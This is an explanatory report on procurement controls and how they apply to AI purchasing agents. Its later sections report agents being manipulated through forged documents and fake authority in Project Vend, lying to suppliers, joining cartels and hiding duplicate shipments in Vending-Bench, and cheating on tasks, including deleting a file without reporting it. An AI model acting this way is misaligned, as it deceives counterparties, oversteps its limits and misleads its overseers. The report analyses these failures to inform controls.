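# Procurement controls for AI purchasing agents

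## How do organisations control what they buy and pay for?

Procurement is the buying of goods and services from outside suppliers. Procurement controls are the rules and checks that keep this work honest and accurate. Under the basic controls, different people handle different parts of a purchase, someone confirms that a vendor is real before the organisation pays it, and each employee may spend only up to a set amount. Accountants and auditors designed these controls for people. Companies are now handing parts of the work to AI purchasing agents ("agents" for short), which are AI systems that can find vendors, place orders or make payments.

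Whether a control still works after that change depends on how it is enforced. A bank that blocks every payment above $5,000 will do so no matter who asks. But an agent has no job to lose, so a rule that works because employees fear being fired may not restrain it.

### From request to payment

Accountants call the whole sequence of buying and paying the procure-to-pay cycle. An imaginary firm of 40 people needs a $3,800 batch of equipment. It follows ordinary steps, similar to those in South Dakota AGA's *Optimizing Your Procurement, P-card, W-9 and Vendor Management Processes* (2026), a set of training slides by the advisory firm Baker Tilly for government accountants. Fraud or error can occur at every step.

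A team lead writes a request and the operations manager approves it. The main danger at this stage is waste, such as a purchase nobody needs or one meant for private use. An employee can also avoid scrutiny by splitting one purchase into several that each fall under the spending limit, the amount above which a purchase needs further approval.

The office manager then collects quotes and picks a vendor. The classic fraud here is the kickback, where a vendor bribes an employee to give it business, often at a bad price. In one case from the South Dakota AGA slides, data analysis showed a jump in spending with one vendor that charged above the market rate. The vendor was the public works director's previous employer, and it was paying the director to overprice the work and steer contracts to it. Carelessness can do similar damage. The Journal of Accountancy describes a business, KitchenCo, whose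 owner did not look closely at how the marketing manager had chosen a vendor that was actually a shell company.

Before the firm can pay a new vendor, the finance manager has to enter it in the vendor master file, the list of approved vendors with their bank details. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, explains that an employee who can both buy things and add vendors can invent a company, attach their own bank account to it and pay it for products that don't exist. A diverted payment is a less noticeable version of this fraud, in which the vendor is genuine but someone has swapped its bank details for their own. The Baker Tilly slides recommend two approvals and a phone call back to the vendor before anyone changes those details.

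Next the office manager sends the purchase order, which may have the wrong quantity or an old price. When the equipment arrives, the team lead counts it and records the delivery. The office manager should not do this, because someone who both orders and receives goods can steal them.

The firm then receives an invoice, which may be inflated, cover goods that never arrived, or repeat an invoice that the firm has already paid. A vendor can send the same bill twice by accident. The bookkeeper compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record (a three-way match) and prepares the payment, and the director releases it. At the end of the month, the finance manager reconciles the firm's records with the bank statement, which should reveal any unauthorised payments.

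### Keeping duties apart

Six people have now handled a $3,800 purchase because of segregation of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines the term in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the "Green Book". The 2025 revision applies to federal agencies from fiscal year 2026, and states, nonprofits and other bodies may also adopt it.

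Under GAO's definition, managers divide key duties among different people so that "no one individual controls all key aspects of a transaction". These duties are authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the assets involved. GAO summarises this as keeping authority, custody and accounting separate. In the 40-person firm, the operations manager and the director hold authority. The team lead has custody of the equipment once it arrives, the bookkeeper does the accounting, and the finance manager checks the result against the bank's records.

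Under this arrangement, a second person may notice an honest mistake that the first person made and would probably make again. The arrangement also makes theft harder, because a thief now has to persuade colleagues to join in, or fool them. The finance manager could add a fake vendor to the file, but could not approve a request, sign for a delivery or release the $3,800.

The main weakness of segregation of duties is collusion, in which one person persuades another to help get around the checks. If the office manager and the team lead agree to record a delivery that never came, the paperwork will look correct. The other weakness is override, in which someone with enough power sets a control aside. For example, the director might tell the bookkeeper to skip the paperwork and pay. GAO says segregation of duties reduces the risk of override but cannot remove it, because people can collude. For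 that reason, the Green Book describes the result as "reasonable, not absolute, assurance".

The most basic form of segregation of duties is the maker-checker rule, or four-eyes principle, under which whoever prepares a transaction cannot also approve it. Under the US Defense Department's rules for purchase cards, set out in *Separation of Duties*, a unit that is short of staff can ask for a waiver to combine many of the key duties, but no waiver lets one person be both the cardholder and the official who approves that card's bills.

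AGA, the association of government accountants, advises in a checklist that people who approve spending should not supervise the staff who enter the data. This is probably because a boss could tell a subordinate what to enter and then approve it, so having two names on the form would not be enough.

Organisations can also build separation of duties into their software. The University of Illinois System's *Segregation of Duties in Enterprise-wide Applications for Procurement and Tracking of Equipment* prohibits certain combinations of access rights. For example, an employee with a purchasing card may not also hold the role that tracks the unit's equipment. A department that wants an exception must write a plan for managing the risk and get approval from three levels of leadership, and the exception expires after two years. Access restrictions do not rely on anybody's honesty, so they are an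 obvious candidate for use with agents. A business with too few people to separate duties needs a compensating control, such as having the owner read the bank statements.

### Why prevention comes first

GAO also sorts controls by when they act. A preventive control, such as the director's approval of the payment, stops an unwanted event before it happens. A detective control, such as the finance manager's monthly reconciliation, finds the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. Many checks can be either, depending on when the firm runs them. For example, comparing a vendor's bank account with employees' accounts prevents a fraud if done before payment and detects one if done after.

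The Green Book tells managers to consider preventive controls first. GAO's reasons are that they are generally the most cost-efficient use of resources and generally work against fraud and improper payments. Timing also matters, because a detective control is only as useful as the correction that follows it. Discovering that $3,800 went to a stranger's account three weeks ago does not recover the money. If managers cannot put a preventive control in place, which GAO expects to be rare, they should strengthen their detective controls and run them sooner.

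GAO points out that controls which make detection and prosecution more likely can also deter people from attempting misuse. A monthly reconciliation can therefore prevent some misuse as well as detect it, at least when the buyers are human.

### Four levels of authority

Products called "AI purchasing agents" differ widely in their purchasing authority, meaning what they may commit the organisation to buy, from whom and for how much, without further approval. This authority can be divided into four levels.

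At the lowest level, an agent recommends. It compares vendors or answers questions about past contracts, and people do everything else.

At the next level, the agent prepares an order that a person must still approve. Procurify, a purchasing software company, sells roughly this kind of agent to mid-sized firms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026). One agent guides an employee through a purchase request and checks it against company policy. Another uses the firm's past purchases to fill in the accounting codes on an order as the employee builds it.

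At the next level of authority, an agent can commit the organisation to a deal. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already run AI negotiators whose agreed terms are binding. Once the agent agrees terms, the company owes the money, even though it hasn't yet paid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the figure in its access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the intended limit, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

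At the top level, an agent makes payments. In October 2026 the payment companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust announced a live pilot in which agents start and complete invoice payments through suppliers' websites (Bramwell, 2026, *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*). The buyer has already approved these invoices, so an agent can have authority to pay without authority to decide what to buy.

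Other products cover most of the purchasing cycle. Levelpath, a procurement software company, says its Ranger platform can run purchasing from the first request through to payment (Lagonsin, 2026, *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement*). This includes finding suppliers, adding them to the buyer's systems and matching invoices. The platform checks lower-value invoices for duplicates, compares them with supplier records, contracts and orders, and routes them for payment. It sends exceptions to a person, with a written reason.

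### When one system holds every duty

Combining the top level with the others removes the separation between them. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) provides an example. It tested 12 AI configurations (each a model plus its settings) on the same 80 payment tasks, with simulated sellers and real settlement in a digital currency. A client sets a budget and asks for an expense report. The agent chooses the seller, pays, can compare what arrived with what it asked for, and writes the report. Within the budget, it has authority over the purchase, custody of the money and control of the accounts. It also decides which checks to perform, so it controls most of the review.

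An agent in that position can cause trouble through honest mistakes. If it misreads a quote, it can carry the same error into the payment, the delivery check and the expense report, and all three will agree. The benchmark catches such errors because fixed tests outside the agent grade its transactions and its report. A firm would need equivalent tests of its own.

Even without AI, organisations have let the same staff control a whole purchase. *Larger governments struggle with segregating duties, too*, from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, describes how staff can end up ordering goods, receiving them and approving the payment when a central finance office asks departments to enter their own invoices. This can happen gradually, as people hand over tasks to save time without intending to remove the control.

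The Green Book gives limited help in deciding which duties one AI system may combine. Its definitions refer to "different people" and to collusion between "two or more employees". A footnote tells managers who rely on AI to execute decisions to control the risks from its data and processing, but does not address combining duties. COSO, the private-sector body whose framework the Green Book adapts, issued its own guidance in 2026.

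Firms can let an agent handle only part of the purchasing cycle. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may approve what, uses a $3,800 payment as an example. A manager delegates limited authority to an agent, covering only approved vendors, and the agent never gets unrestricted access to the company's bank account. The agent proposes the payment, a ledger sets aside the money, and a separate gateway issues a single-use permission. If a person later approves a larger payment, the agent's own limits do not change.

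Levelpath's customers can switch off agent actions at individual steps. Lagonsin gives the example of an approval agent that may approve requests but not reject them, so every rejection goes to a person. This protects employees from unfair refusals, but it is backwards as a spending control, because approval is the step that allows money to be spent.

### The $3,800 purchase with an agent

The 40-person firm could hand over nearly everything.

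| Step | Who does it now | What the agent could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Team lead | Notice the need and draft the request |
| Approval | Operations manager | Approve any purchase within its limit |
| Vendor choice | Office manager | Collect quotes, rank vendors, pick one |
| Vendor master file | Finance manager | Add the vendor and its bank details |
| Order | Office manager | Write and send the order |
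| Delivery | Team lead | Record the delivery |
| Invoice | Bookkeeper | Match the invoice and prepare the payment |
| Payment | Director | Release the money |
| Reconciliation | Finance manager | Compare the records with the bank statement |

An agent that only recommends would rank the vendors. One that prepares orders would also draft the request and the order. Once it can commit the firm to a purchase, it takes over the operations manager's approval and the office manager's choice of vendor. If it can also pay, it can replace the director, and nothing technical prevents the firm from also letting it manage the vendor file and do the reconciliation.

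Delivery of physical goods is difficult for an agent to confirm. In the benchmark, the agents bought data, which they could inspect themselves. With equipment, an agent can record only what a courier's tracking page shows or an employee reports, so somebody at the firm still has to open the boxes and count the items.

It is fairer to compare the agent with the controls organisations actually use than with a perfect version of the old process. The South Dakota AGA slides put the typical limit for a single purchase on an employee's card at $5,000, with a monthly review of the statement. Many organisations would therefore let one employee buy this equipment alone and check the receipt later. But that employee usually doesn't also control the vendor file, release bank payments and reconcile the account. In the full process, a fake invoice for $3,800 goes undetected only if the bookkeeper, the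 director and the finance manager all miss it. If the agent holds all those duties, the invoice goes undetected if that one system misses it.

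## How well do these controls work on people?

Organisations rely heavily on procurement controls, but good evidence of how well they work is scarce. Most figures come from surveys of fraud investigators. A few field experiments in government purchasing give more reliable evidence, but on narrower questions.

### What fraud investigators report

The main survey is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. About a fifth of the cases involved billing schemes, such as invoices from shell companies, and these lasted a median of 14 months.

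Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors supplied almost a third. Only about 5% of the frauds first came to light through account reconciliation.

ACFE also asked which of 18 controls each organisation had when the fraud happened, and compared losses at organisations with and without each one. Six of the controls are shown here.

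| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference | Median duration with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% | 10 / 18 months |
| Data monitoring and analysis | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% | 9 / 16 months |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% | 8 / 16 months |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 12 / 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% | 8 / 12 months |
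| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% | 12 / 12 months |

Job rotation and mandatory vacations are on the list because some frauds need constant upkeep. A bookkeeper who hides a theft by adjusting the records every week risks being caught when a colleague takes over for two weeks.

When ACFE asked investigators for the main weakness behind each fraud, they blamed a lack of controls in 33% of cases, override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. Frauds by owners and executives cost a median of $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for those by ordinary employees.

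Collusion was also common, with about half of the cases involving more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 for a lone perpetrator and $324,000 for groups of three or more. The median duration was 12 months for both, so the groups took money about six times as fast. This fits the idea that accomplices can defeat controls that would have stopped one person, but another possible explanation is that bigger schemes need more people.

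Most victims never got their money back. 56% recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything, which supports GAO's advice to consider preventive controls first.

### Why these figures cannot rank the controls

The data show only that controls are "associated with" lower losses, as ACFE says. The table therefore doesn't show which controls work best, even though ACFE elsewhere calls some of them "most effective".

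The comparison takes one control at a time, so it can't separate that control's effect from the many other ways in which organisations differ. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses, including some that were unlikely to stop a fake invoice. Codes of conduct did as well as surprise audits. Organisations with employee support programmes had 36% lower losses, even though their frauds lasted just as long. A more likely explanation than the controls themselves is that well-run organisations tend to have codes of conduct, support programmes and careful managers all at once. Size also affects the comparison, because small businesses have far fewer of these controls.

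How ACFE collected the cases is another problem. Certified investigators volunteered them in an online survey, each describing the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. The investigation had to be finished and the investigator reasonably sure who did it. The $104,000 median is therefore for investigators' largest solved cases, and the typical fraud is probably smaller.

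The survey also contains only frauds that somebody detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on what happened after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, when extra scrutiny of its former clients exposed frauds that were already under way. The paper covers fraud at large listed companies, so the fraction may be quite different for fake invoices.

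Undetected frauds can make a control look better than it is. Suppose nine firms with data monitoring and nine without it each suffer one fraud. In both groups, five firms lose $50,000 and four lose $150,000. The monitored firms find all nine frauds, so their median detected loss is $50,000. The other firms find only the four large ones, so their median is $150,000. Monitoring seems to cut losses by two-thirds, even though both groups lost the same amount.

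Missing cases can also hide a control's success. If a bank rejects a fraudulent payment, there is no loss and probably no investigation, so the survey would not show the success of a control that blocked every attempted fraud.

The controls probably account for some of the difference in the table, because catching a fraud early limits how much someone can take. Frauds that ended within six months cost a median of $40,000, compared with $1,115,000 for those that ran for more than five years. But how much each control contributes is unknown, and the survey is better evidence of how controls fail than of which ones to adopt.

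### When an approval costs more than it saves

Fraud cases also don't show what a control costs. If slow approvals make a firm overpay for printer paper, there is no theft to investigate.

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a large experiment that measured the costs of such controls in Punjab, Pakistan. It was run with the provincial government and about 600 procurement officers, who buy supplies for schools, clinics and other public offices. An officer would collect quotes, choose a vendor and confirm the delivery, then take the paperwork to the local branch of the Accountant General, an independent agency that approved each payment in advance. If the branch wasn't satisfied, it could demand more documents, and the vendor had to wait for payment.

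The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. The first carried on as before. The second received more autonomy. Each officer in it got 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) to spend without advance approval, and the finance department issued a checklist that limited which documents the Accountant General could demand for other purchases. The third could earn bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary for getting good value. The fourth got both the autonomy and the bonuses.

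To compare prices fairly, the researchers recorded the exact features of each item in about 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, such as paper and cleaning products. Offices had plenty of room to improve. According to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the experiment, they paid from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25.

Officers with more autonomy paid about 9% less, and they bought the same kinds of goods as before. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3%, which was too little to distinguish from no effect.

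The results varied widely between districts, which the averages don't show. Bandiera and colleagues measured how slow each Accountant General's branch was by the share of purchases it approved in June, the last month of the financial year. Unspent budgets expire then, so a branch that delays approvals will have many of them in June. Autonomy made no difference to prices where the June share was below 22%, but it reduced them by up to 15% under slower branches. Bonuses reduced prices by 6% under prompt branches and had no effect where more than 48% of approvals came in June, presumably because officers there had little control over what they paid.

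Delays raise prices partly because vendors are paid after delivery and charge more if they expect a long wait. This can't be the whole explanation, because vendors would have had to charge interest of 242% a year to account for the savings. Officers had also been choosing vendors who could offer credit or help get the paperwork approved. With more autonomy, they cared less about these services and spent less time negotiating with the branch. They also spent 16% more time on procurement, which seems to explain much of the fall in prices.

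Some branches may have been demanding bribes and others may just have been slow, but the June measure doesn't distinguish between them. In either case, Bandiera and colleagues argue that someone with a veto improves purchasing only if they are better behaved than the buyer they monitor, because if both are corrupt, each can take a cut.

The officers also had good reason to care more about paperwork than price. When asked what would damage their careers, they named incomplete documents as a severe problem much more often than overpaying.

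The experiment covered only cheap, standard goods bought by one provincial government, and it measured prices, not theft. The researchers had not planned in advance to compare fast and slow branches, so that result deserves a bit more caution than the average effect. Over a longer period, greater autonomy might also attract dishonest officers, but there was no sign that officers abused it during the experiment. The highest prices, where one would expect abuse to show up, also fell.

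Officers could spend only a fixed amount of cash without advance approval, and auditors still reviewed that spending after the end of the year. For these purchases, the government got better prices with a spending limit and a later audit instead of advance approval, so the result does not support removing all controls.

### Blocking, revealing and deterring

Controls can work by three mechanisms. They can block a bad transaction, reveal it, or deter someone from attempting it.

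The mechanism a control uses becomes clear when an employee who is stealing from the firm has already booked a one-way flight abroad and doesn't care about being caught. A bank that rejects payments above $5,000 still stops this person from making a $20,000 payment. A monthly reconciliation won't stop the theft, but it will show the firm what happened. A code of conduct that threatens dismissal won't deter an employee who is already leaving.

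This differs from the distinction between preventive and detective controls, which is about timing. Blocking and deterring both prevent fraud, but deterrence works only through the buyer's expectations. Many controls use more than one mechanism.

| Control | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit at the bank | Blocks | A sensible limit that the buyer can't change |
| Software access restrictions | Blocks | Someone else controlling the permissions |
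| Approval by a second person | Blocks and deters | An approver who is independent and actually looks |
| Three-way match before payment | Blocks | A truthful delivery record |
| Data monitoring | Reveals and deters; blocks if it can stop a payment | Someone following up the warnings |
| Bank reconciliation | Reveals and deters | A reviewer who didn't make the payments |
| Surprise audit | Reveals and deters | Reliable records, and penalties that matter |
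| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | Reveals and deters | A replacement who sees the same work |
| Tip line | Reveals and deters | People who notice a fraud and will report it |
| Code of conduct backed by dismissal | Deters | A buyer with something to lose |

Segregation of duties uses all three mechanisms. It stops a bookkeeper from releasing a payment, gives the director a chance to notice an odd invoice, and deters a thief who would have to ask a colleague for help, because the colleague might report the request.

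### How much fear achieves

People who commit fraud risk losing their jobs and being prosecuted. In the ACFE cases, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement. These figures cover only people whom the threat of punishment failed to stop, so they don't measure how many others it deterred.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in Brazil, reported in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Litschig and Zamboni, 2018). The federal audit agency randomly selected 120 municipalities and warned their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. The agency then audited municipalities from both the warned group and the rest of the country. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption was about 15 percentage points lower in the warned group.

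Auditors visited both groups, so the auditors' ability to find corruption can't explain the gap. Officials in the warned municipalities behaved better because they thought an audit was more likely. They may have moved some corruption to other funds or to later years, but the researchers couldn't check this.

The same warning had no detectable effect on local health services, where patients reported missing doctors and closed clinics. Litschig and Zamboni suggest that penalties there are weaker and harder to apply. Health workers can at most lose their jobs, and they can dispute a complaint about opening hours, whereas procurement officials can face fines or prison and have to document every step of a purchase. If they are right, deterrence needs both a serious penalty and evidence that is hard to dispute.

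Even a guaranteed audit leaves a lot of fraud. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia and raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% for some of them. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with what officials said they had spent. When officials knew they would be audited, the share of money missing fell from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's summary of the study, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*.

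Fear can also push people in the wrong direction. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that public bodies in Chile held fewer open auctions after an audit and gave more contracts directly to vendors they had picked themselves, although the government wanted the reverse. The auditors' checklist had 53 possible checks for auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts, so officers who held an auction had many more chances to be caught in a mistake.

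Legal penalties for these mistakes were fairly rare. Even so, 73% of the officers surveyed thought the overall consequences were at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. They worried about their careers, reputations and self-respect. They responded by choosing the procedure with fewer checks, which was also less competitive.

Nobody knows how much of the benefit of controls that both detect and deter fraud, such as surprise audits, comes from each effect. The 50% difference in the ACFE figures might come mostly from auditors finding frauds sooner, or mostly from employees stealing less because an auditor could arrive at any time. An audit can still find an AI agent's bad payments, but it may not deter the agent from making them.

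## How does a purchasing agent go wrong, compared with an employee?

An employee who steals from a firm wants the money, which makes theft fairly predictable. The thief needs somewhere to send the money, such as a shell company or a friendly vendor, and has to hide the theft. Many fraud controls are meant to detect one of these two things. For example, a firm may compare its vendors' bank accounts with its employees' accounts to find where stolen money is going.

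An AI agent usually has no use for the money, so a vendor can't win it over with a kickback. That could change. The AI company Anthropic has suggested that more capable AIs may one day have reasons to acquire resources without human oversight. For now, an agent is more likely to lose money by being talked into a bad deal, misreading a document, or forgetting what it has already bought. It may also break a rule to finish a task and then leave the problem out of its report.

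Employees do all of these things too, but more slowly. Suppose a supplier sells lamps in boxes of 12 and the buyer thinks each box is a single lamp. A bookkeeper might place three wrong orders before the first delivery arrives and someone notices the extra lamps, while an agent could place 300 in that time.

### An AI shopkeeper

The best-known example of an agent running a business is Project Vend, which Anthropic began in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. A version of Anthropic's Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It found suppliers, decided what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, who soon tried to make it misbehave.

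The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old, and the shop lost money. For a while, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research. The shop's largest drop in value came when Claudius bought a lot of these cubes to sell at a loss.

Claudius also failed to learn from corrections. An employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they were 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A manager can usually correct an employee once and expect the correction to last.

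Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and could always see what it had paid for each item. It could compare suppliers using a web browser, and it also had shops in New York and London. It worked with two other AI agents, one that supervised it and one that made merchandise.

But Anthropic still gave Claudius no access to a payment system, so that it would always have to check with a person before making a purchase. The second phase therefore tested the judgement of an agent that couldn't spend money on its own.

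Claudius could make promises without going through that human. A product engineer asked whether it would agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. The supervising agent drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, which amounted to a bet on the price of onions. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they cost more than $260, the shop would pay the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference.

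Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. A person checking each purchase might have missed the problem, because the shop wasn't buying anything. If an organisation limits only an agent's payments, the agent can still make commitments.

Claudius also mishandled a staff vote on a name for the supervising agent, which had the role of CEO. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and someone else said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius believed this without evidence. The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO of the business. The people overseeing the project had to take control back from him.

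This was a joke, but the weakness behind it matters for purchasing. A bookkeeper knows who the director is and would be suspicious of a message saying otherwise. Claudius decided who its boss was based on a chat message. If an agent takes approvals from its boss, anyone who can convince it that they are the boss can approve a payment.

### What made the shop better

Anthropic says forcing Claudius to follow procedures was "among the most impactful changes" it made. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, Anthropic instructed it to check both with its research tools before answering. Customers got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were more realistic.

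The shop did start making money, and its weekly results stayed positive from October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It's hard to say how much of this came from the procedures, because the models and tools improved over the same period and Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Procedures probably help agents for a slightly different reason than they help people. An employee may skip a price check out of laziness or haste, and a checklist makes the omission visible. Claudius seems to have skipped it because its instructions didn't include it. This kind of failure is easy to fix if someone has thought of it beforehand, but nobody had written a procedure about onions.

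### The newsroom test

Anthropic's staff were friendly testers, so the company also offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern ran the three-week test from mid-November 2025 and described it in an article that also appeared in To Vima.

The first version of Claudius used the old Sonnet 3.7 model. It held firm with a handful of customers, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last one day. Another accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more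 than $1,000.

The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent, refused such requests for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story came back with a forged PDF stating that the business existed to bring fun to the newsroom, and fake minutes in which its board suspended both profit-making and the supervisor's approval power. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything became free again.

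Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius may have malfunctioned because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. As the window fills, the model can lose track of its original instructions. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells.

The journalists had permission to do all this and faced no punishment if they succeeded. An employee who forged board minutes to get a free PlayStation would risk being fired and perhaps prosecuted. Deterrence therefore still helps protect an agent by discouraging people from trying to fool it, but it works less well on strangers who can send the agent an email or an invoice from another country.

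### Andon Labs' shops in 2026

At least some agents have become harder to fool since then. Before a Fortune conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 of the magazine's journalists try an agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. An editor then sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as official, but Vendo refused again. This is a better result than the newsroom test, but if the letter asked for the same sort of goods, Vendo may have objected to the goods without noticing the forgery.

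Vendo mainly struggled to keep track of its work. It received dozens of requests at once and lost several orders. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. A manager might suspect an employee who kept such records of pocketing the money, but in Vendo's case the money was still there and the supplies hadn't been ordered.

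Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told Fortune that the vending machine in Anthropic's office now does so well that he doubts people could do much better. The company's larger businesses have done worse. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model and had a $21,000 budget. By May, Mona had spent over $16,000 and brought in $5,700 in sales (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of the spending went to normal setup costs, but Mona had also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu.

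Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the context window was the cause. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona no longer has the information that it placed the order.

The gloves would have passed most fraud controls. They came from a real vendor, and the order, delivery and invoice were presumably all for 3,000, so a three-way match would have found no discrepancy. A thief would have little reason to make a purchase like this, which may be why controls designed around theft don't check for it. The first step, when somebody asks whether the firm needs the item, should catch it.

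The café hadn't recovered by the autumn. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that it makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that Mona's own running costs match or exceed revenue on many days. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco has a similar memory problem. Its agent, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent will still follow a spending rule months after writing it.

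### Cheating suppliers on the firm's behalf

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, to compare models on the same task. Each model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers are dishonest and may quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal. The model is told that only its final bank balance counts.

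The newer models are good at purchasing, but several of them also lie. The results below come mainly from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). The details on Claude Opus 5 also draw on TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
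| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Made up rival bids; joined price cartels when competing with other models |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused to join cartels |

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its last distributor had charged. Both statements count as lies under Andon Labs' definition, which requires that the model had the true figure in front of it or that its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

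Employees sometimes do this too, especially if they earn a bonus for low prices. But most purchasing controls protect the firm from its buyer, and here the buyer is cheating a supplier on the firm's behalf. In the accounts, the lie about the sodas would look like a good negotiation. The firm would find out when the supplier complained or sued.

Grok's habit is perhaps the most worrying for a real business. When a supplier mistakenly sent the same order twice, Grok kept quiet and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so a single bad decision could become its standard practice.

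Lying doesn't seem necessary for success, since the model that made the most money never lied. The models were also tested only in a simulation, with an extreme instruction, and a firm that told its agent to bargain honestly might see less lying. Still, a firm could naturally tell a purchasing agent to "get the best price", which isn't very far from what these models were told.

### Breaking rules to finish the job

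The security company Gray Swan has measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks outside purchasing. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, it ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Among Google's models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate of any model tested (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

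Cheating here means taking a shortcut that makes the task look finished, such as tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A purchasing agent could take a similar shortcut if a rule required three quotes and it could find only two.

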